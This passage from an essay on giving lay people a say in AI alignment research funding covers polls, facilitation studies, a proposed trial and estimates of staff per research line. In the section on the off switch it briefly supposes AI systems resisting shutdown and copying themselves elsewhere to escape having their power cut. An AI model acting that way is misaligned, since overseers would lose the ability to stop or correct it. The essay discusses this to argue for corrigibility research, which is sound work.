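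Dropping unusual opinions from a summary is a serious weakness when setting a research agenda. Lay participation is supposed to supply questions that experts have missed, and such a question may come from one person in a thousand, so the summary could leave out the most valuable submission. An AI system could still group similar questions, as long as a person read everything it left out or could not place.

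Using AI to chair a discussion is riskier. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked 879 people, in groups of three, to divide real donations among charities after five-minute discussions. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but they shifted some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants preferred having a facilitator, mostly because it seemed inclusive, although it did not make participation more equal. On a reserve of £2.7 million, a shift of 5.5 points would move almost £150,000, and the participants might well be pleased with the discussion.

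Those two studies used models from 2025, and newer models may do better. But Anthis and colleagues tested more recent models in a different role, as representatives of simulated people, and still found that irrelevant factors affected the outcome. In 5,947 discussions about dividing a budget, agents had more influence if they spoke later or if their instructions told them to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 also had more influence than those based on four other models. A participant who could afford a better model, or who knew how to instruct it, would have an advantage.

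Anthis and colleagues then tried the idea with 746 Americans. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 when people themselves joined a discussion with AI agents, 6.9 when an agent spoke for them, and 6.1 when a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the policy. Most said their agent had represented them accurately, although one felt it had been "steamrolled". People also changed their views slightly more when they took part directly. A funder that wants informed opinions should therefore be reluctant to use agents in place of people. Some funders will probably be tempted to do so, because agents are already in public use on the platform that *Habermolt* (2026) describes.

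### A trial of lay involvement

A group of funders could test lay involvement on research they already planned to fund. In the trial proposed here, they would plan 40 calls for proposals worth £500,000 each, enough for about five small projects, and arrange them in 20 pairs with similar subjects. Experts would draft every call. Each call would also have ten lay members. The organisers would recruit them, brief them and ask for their priorities before anyone knew which calls would involve them, as Boivin and colleagues did in Quebec.

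A coin toss would then decide which call in each pair had lay involvement. In that call, the ten lay members would help revise the draft, check the translation of their concerns, and vote on which sound proposals to fund. In the other, ten more researchers would do the same work in the same time, and nobody would see the lay members' votes. Without the extra researchers, any difference between the calls might come from having more people look at the draft. Different staff should run the two calls so that ideas do not pass between them.

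| Outcome | Measurement | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Change in priorities | How far the funded projects depart from the experts' draft | When the grants are awarded |
| Scientific quality | Number of sound proposals, and reviewers' technical scores | When the grants are awarded |
| Relevance | Affected people's ratings of whether a project answers the original concern | At the award and at the end of the project |
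| Usefulness | Whether a developer, employer or regulator changed something because of the result | Two years after the project |
| Neglected risks | Share of the money for harms that nobody has yet experienced | When the grants are awarded |
| Cost | Payments, staff time and weeks of delay | Throughout |

The people who judge the projects should not know which calls involved lay members. For the main outcome, they would decide which call in each pair had moved further from its draft. If lay involvement made no difference, either call in a pair would be equally likely to be chosen, and there would be a 4% chance that one group of calls, those with lay members or those without, would be chosen in 15 or more of the 20 pairs. If lay involvement led to the bigger change in 80% of pairs, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

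The other outcomes matter because a bigger change is not necessarily a better one. With about 100 projects on each side, the trial could detect a very large difference in usefulness but would probably miss a modest one. The funders would have spent the £20 million for the research anyway. If lay involvement added £20,000 to each of 20 calls, and the extra researchers cost about the same, the trial would add roughly £800,000, plus the cost of recruiting and briefing the lay members and judging the results. The funders should publish their planned analysis before the coin toss and commit to publishing the results, including any sign that the calls with lay members attracted weaker proposals.

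## What the alignment agenda would probably gain and lose

No funder has run such a trial, so predicting the result means comparing what alignment researchers work on now with what the public says it wants. The evidence on both is rough because nobody keeps a full count of the researchers, and pollsters ask people what worries them about AI rather than which studies they would pay for.

### Where the researchers are now

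The most detailed estimates are in Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025). Arb sorted the field into about 70 lines of research and guessed how many people worked full time on most of them in the year to November 2025. Here are some of the largest lines, and some smaller ones that bear on the public's concerns:

| Line of research | Full-time staff |
|---|---|
| Training models to behave better by correcting their outputs | More than 500 |
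| Working out the computations inside a model | 100–200 |
| Filters and monitors that block harmful behaviour | 100 or more |
| Tests of what models can do | 100 or more |
| Attacking models to find their faults | 100 or more |
| Monitoring models' written reasoning | 10–100 |
| Tests for scheming, where a model secretly pursues its own aims | 30–60 |
| Tests of honesty, sycophancy, resistance to shutdown and similar traits | 20–50 |
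| Getting safe work out of a model that may be working against its developers | 5–50 |
| Whose values a system should follow | 5–15 |
| Getting models to accept correction and shutdown (two lines) | 2–20 |

These figures are guesses, as their wide ranges suggest. Arb's staff spent about two hours on each entry, used only public information and say they specialize in almost none of the subjects. The rows can't be added up, because the same person may be counted in several. Arb also marks its headcounts for companies' safety teams "Not counting the AIs", and headcount measures effort less well as AI systems do more of the research.

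*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts about 600 full-time staff in the whole technical field, and another 500 in non-technical work such as policy. Arb has more than 500 in the top row alone. The totals probably differ because the two counts define the field differently, with Arb including the teams at most AI companies that turn a raw model into a usable product. Many of those people would presumably say their job is to make the chatbot better, so the largest line of alignment research is also the most commercial.

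Arb also estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of the staff at each of five large AI companies. A lay panel might reasonably ask why the teams are so small before discussing how to divide them.

### What the public says it wants

In late September 2026, pollsters asked 2,140 American adults how important various aims should be in their government's approach to AI. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about eight in ten called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting American workers. About half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. According to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly.

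People also worry that AI will weaken their abilities. When Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,023 American adults in June 2025, about half expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively and at forming relationships. This is similar to the worry about overreliance that topped the 2023 risk ranking with OpenAI, but it comes from a much larger sample.

Few surveys ask experts and the public the same questions. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws on surveys of more than 5,000 adults and 1,013 experts who had presented or published at AI conferences. Nearly two-thirds of the public expected AI to cause job losses, compared with 39% of the experts (*AI experts are optimistic but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows*, 2025). The share who were more concerned than excited about AI was 51% among the public and 15% among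 the experts. Both groups wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives, and most people in both thought the government was regulating it too little.

These experts were not alignment researchers, many of whom worry a great deal about AI, so the survey can't show how far the public differs from the people who set the alignment agenda. The survey is also two years old, and Americans have since become more worried, particularly young adults, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

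A funder can't derive a research agenda from any of these answers. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate around the clock. He might want retraining, a pension or a law against driverless trucks, but a better test for scheming wouldn't help him. Even the phrase "keeping AI under human control" is ambiguous. One person may be thinking of a machine that escapes from its makers and another of a bank that lets software refuse loans. None of these pollsters seems to have asked people how they would divide money among research topics.

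### Present harms or loss of control

One prediction is that lay input would move effort away from catastrophic risk and towards present harms, overreliance, monitoring after release and human oversight. A rival prediction is that the public also wants more work on loss of control, so AI companies' commercial priorities would lose the most. Both imply more research on human oversight, but they differ on whether work on catastrophic risk would shrink.

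Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the best test of the prediction that lay people would turn away from loss of control, because it asked people to choose which concerned them more. Of American adults, 52% picked "AI being used by humans to do harm to humanity" and 33% picked autonomous AI agents doing the harm. This gives the prediction limited support, because the alternative was misuse, not present harm, and someone who uses AI to make a biological weapon could also cause a catastrophe. A third of the public is also a large minority. If people divided a budget in those proportions, autonomous agents would get 33 ÷ (52 + 33), or 39% of it.

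In the same poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. In a June survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, which favours tighter regulation, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). Even in the 2023 ranking, when far fewer people had used a chatbot, advanced AI came third among the categories about particular risks.

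Several things could inflate these numbers. Respondents give up nothing by rating a danger as serious, and few will say they are unconcerned about extinction. Advocates of regulation may also word questions to favour their view. The Quinnipiac and CBS polls came out in September 2026, when warnings about rogue AI agents were in the news, and a panel that met in a quieter year might care less. Still, several pollsters got similar answers with different wordings, and there is no sign in their results that the public would want less research on loss of control.

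The evidence against commercial priorities is more consistent. Most Americans say they would accept slower AI development for the sake of safety. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require developers to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% preferred keeping rules on AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred developing it as fast as possible with fewer rules. Because Gallup's question combined safety with data security, some people may have been thinking mainly of their privacy.

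The rival prediction therefore better describes what people want, at least in the United States, where all these polls took place. The prediction about present harms is right that lay people would add work on overreliance, but probably wrong that they would take the money from research on catastrophic risk.

### Which lines would grow

The off switch is the clearest case of a popular demand with few researchers behind it. A company can easily build a switch, but a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal afterwards. Researchers call a system that accepts correction and shutdown "corrigible". Arb lists two lines of research on corrigibility, with between one and ten people on each. Other researchers test whether current models resist shutdown, but at most a few dozen people seem to work on the problem, which 86% of voters want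 solved.

Those voters may have had a law in mind instead of research. A regulator could require data centres to have a way of cutting the power, without any work from alignment researchers. But cutting the power is not "guaranteed" to work, because a capable system might copy itself elsewhere first. If a facilitator explained this to a panel, the panel would probably ask for both the law and the research.

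Testing for sycophancy and dependence would also grow. Perhaps 20 to 50 people do this work now, and they study many other traits too. Research on how released models affect their users would grow as well, though Arb's catalogue doesn't list it separately. Experts already recognise the need for this research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists "downstream impact assessment" beside "loss-of-control risk assessment". Lay people would add few topics to the experts' list in this area, but they could change how many people work on each one.

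Some of the public's greatest worries would add nothing to the alignment agenda. Job losses are a matter for economists and governments, and much of the work on misuse belongs to security and policing. Arb leaves misuse, policy and resilience out of its catalogue. The organisers of a lay exercise would have to choose between discarding such concerns, as the type 1 diabetes partnership did with questions about a cure, and letting some alignment funding go to other fields. If they let participants decide, this shift in funding could be the biggest change the exercise produces.

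### Which lines would hardly move

Lay input would have the least effect on the choice of technical method. Sparse coding, for example, breaks a model's internal activity into components that people can interpret. Arb estimates that 50 to 100 people worked on it in 2025. That year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave it a lower priority because it had done badly in experiments on practical tasks. Wanting AI kept under human control is not a reason to prefer sparse coding to other methods. A lay panel could say that finding hidden faults matters more than explaining decisions to customers, but researchers would still choose the methods.

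Research on testing what models can do would probably stay about the same size, because the public wants these tests and so do experts, companies and governments. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30% said companies should stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, which would require better tests.

The large commercial line at the top of the table would hardly change either, even though the public would give it the lowest priority. A panel that advises a government or a charity doesn't control what companies spend on it.

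### How large a shift

The size of the shift depends mainly on whether lay people control any money. A Top 10 list that funders can ignore is a weak mechanism. If 17% of its priorities led to a funded project, as in medicine, the list would produce 1.7 projects. Researchers often cite a list to support work they had already planned. If half of those projects would have happened anyway, the list would change only 0.85 projects in a programme of 60.

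With a strong mechanism, the funder reserves a tenth of its money, enough for six projects, and lay people help choose them. Some of these would be projects the scientists would have picked anyway. If two of the six were, the reserve would replace four of the scientists' choices with different projects.

The table extends this to the whole field, using the estimate of 600 technical staff. Two of its other inputs are guesses: the share of staff who depend on funders outside the companies, set at half, and the share of choices that would be the same without lay people.

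| Mechanism | Calculation | Share that changes |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 list with no money attached | 10 × 17% × ½ = 0.85 of 60 projects | 1.4% of one programme |
| One funder reserves a tenth | 6 × ⅔ = 4 of 60 projects | 6.7% of one programme |
| Every outside funder reserves a tenth | 300 staff × 10% × ⅔ = 20 people | 3.3% of the field |
| Companies do the same | 600 staff × 10% × ⅔ = 40 people | 6.7% of the field |

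The guess about overlap matters less than the size of the reserve. If lay people and scientists never agreed, the outside funders' reserves would move 30 people instead of 20. If they agreed two-thirds of the time, the reserves would move 10. The medical rate could also be too low for alignment, which has so few large funders that one good list could reach them all. But it could be too high, because British medicine has had two decades to get used to such lists, and one of its largest funders has a standing call for them.

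A shift of 20 people would be small for the field as a whole but large for some parts of it. In a line of research with 500 staff, it would be a change of at most 4%. The same 20 people could double the number testing for sycophancy and related faults, or they could at least double the number working on corrigibility.

Public pressure can direct more money to research than any of these panels. OpenAI's two calls for research after reports of delusions involving chatbots offered more money than reserving a tenth of the Alignment Project's funding would provide. The advantage of a panel is that it can direct money to a problem before anyone is harmed.

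### What the field would give up

Every project that lay people choose would displace another. The money set aside for these projects would come from government and charitable funding, some of which supports work that neither companies nor the public ask for. Companies would keep paying for commercial research, although the public would rather the cuts fell there.

Arb's catalogue includes several very small lines of this kind. For example, it estimates that five to ten people work on mathematical proofs that a safety method would succeed given enough data and computing power, and it lists the UK AI Security Institute as their funder. If a lay reserve displaced two grants in this area, each employing two people, the line would lose four people, or 40% to 80% of its staff. If these proofs turned out to be the only reliable way to check systems more capable than people, the field would have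 suffered a serious loss in exchange for a few studies of overreliance.

This is a serious objection to a carelessly designed reserve, but the typical loss would be smaller than it suggests. A reserve for six projects would displace only the six that reviewers ranked just above the cut-off, and lay people would replace them with projects that scientists had already judged sound. However, unusual ideas often divide reviewers and so end up close to the cut-off, where they could be displaced. A funder could reduce this risk by exempting from displacement any line of research with fewer than ten people working on it.

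Advocates can also reply that new staff could take on the new questions, so nobody would have to leave a harder problem. Arb estimates that the field is growing by about 20% a year, or 120 people on a base of 600. Twenty people would be two months' growth. But those newcomers would otherwise have worked on something else, and they need experienced researchers to supervise them.

The reply is stronger when the new questions attract people who would never have joined the field. An experiment on how payroll clerks check an AI system's work needs someone who knows how to study workplaces, and a mathematician who works on proofs would be a poor choice. There seem to be plenty of candidates for some of this work. OpenAI's first call on mental health drew more applications than the first round of the Alignment Project, although the number of applications is weak evidence of their quality.

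Money from new funders would help more than new staff. If a health funder paid for research on emotional dependence, or an employers' body paid for research on oversight at work, alignment would gain the studies and lose nothing. Lay involvement might make such funders more willing to contribute, as it may have done for the MS Society's trial of simvastatin. But the trial's other funders might otherwise have spent their money on other medical research, in which case patients with different diseases lost the research it would have paid for.

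How much this matters depends on which problems lay people choose. The objection that they would draw researchers away from harder problems assumes that they would choose easier ones. If a panel prioritized being able to switch AI systems off and assigned half of those 20 people to it, corrigibility would gain ten researchers, an increase of at least 50% in one of the smallest and hardest areas of the field.
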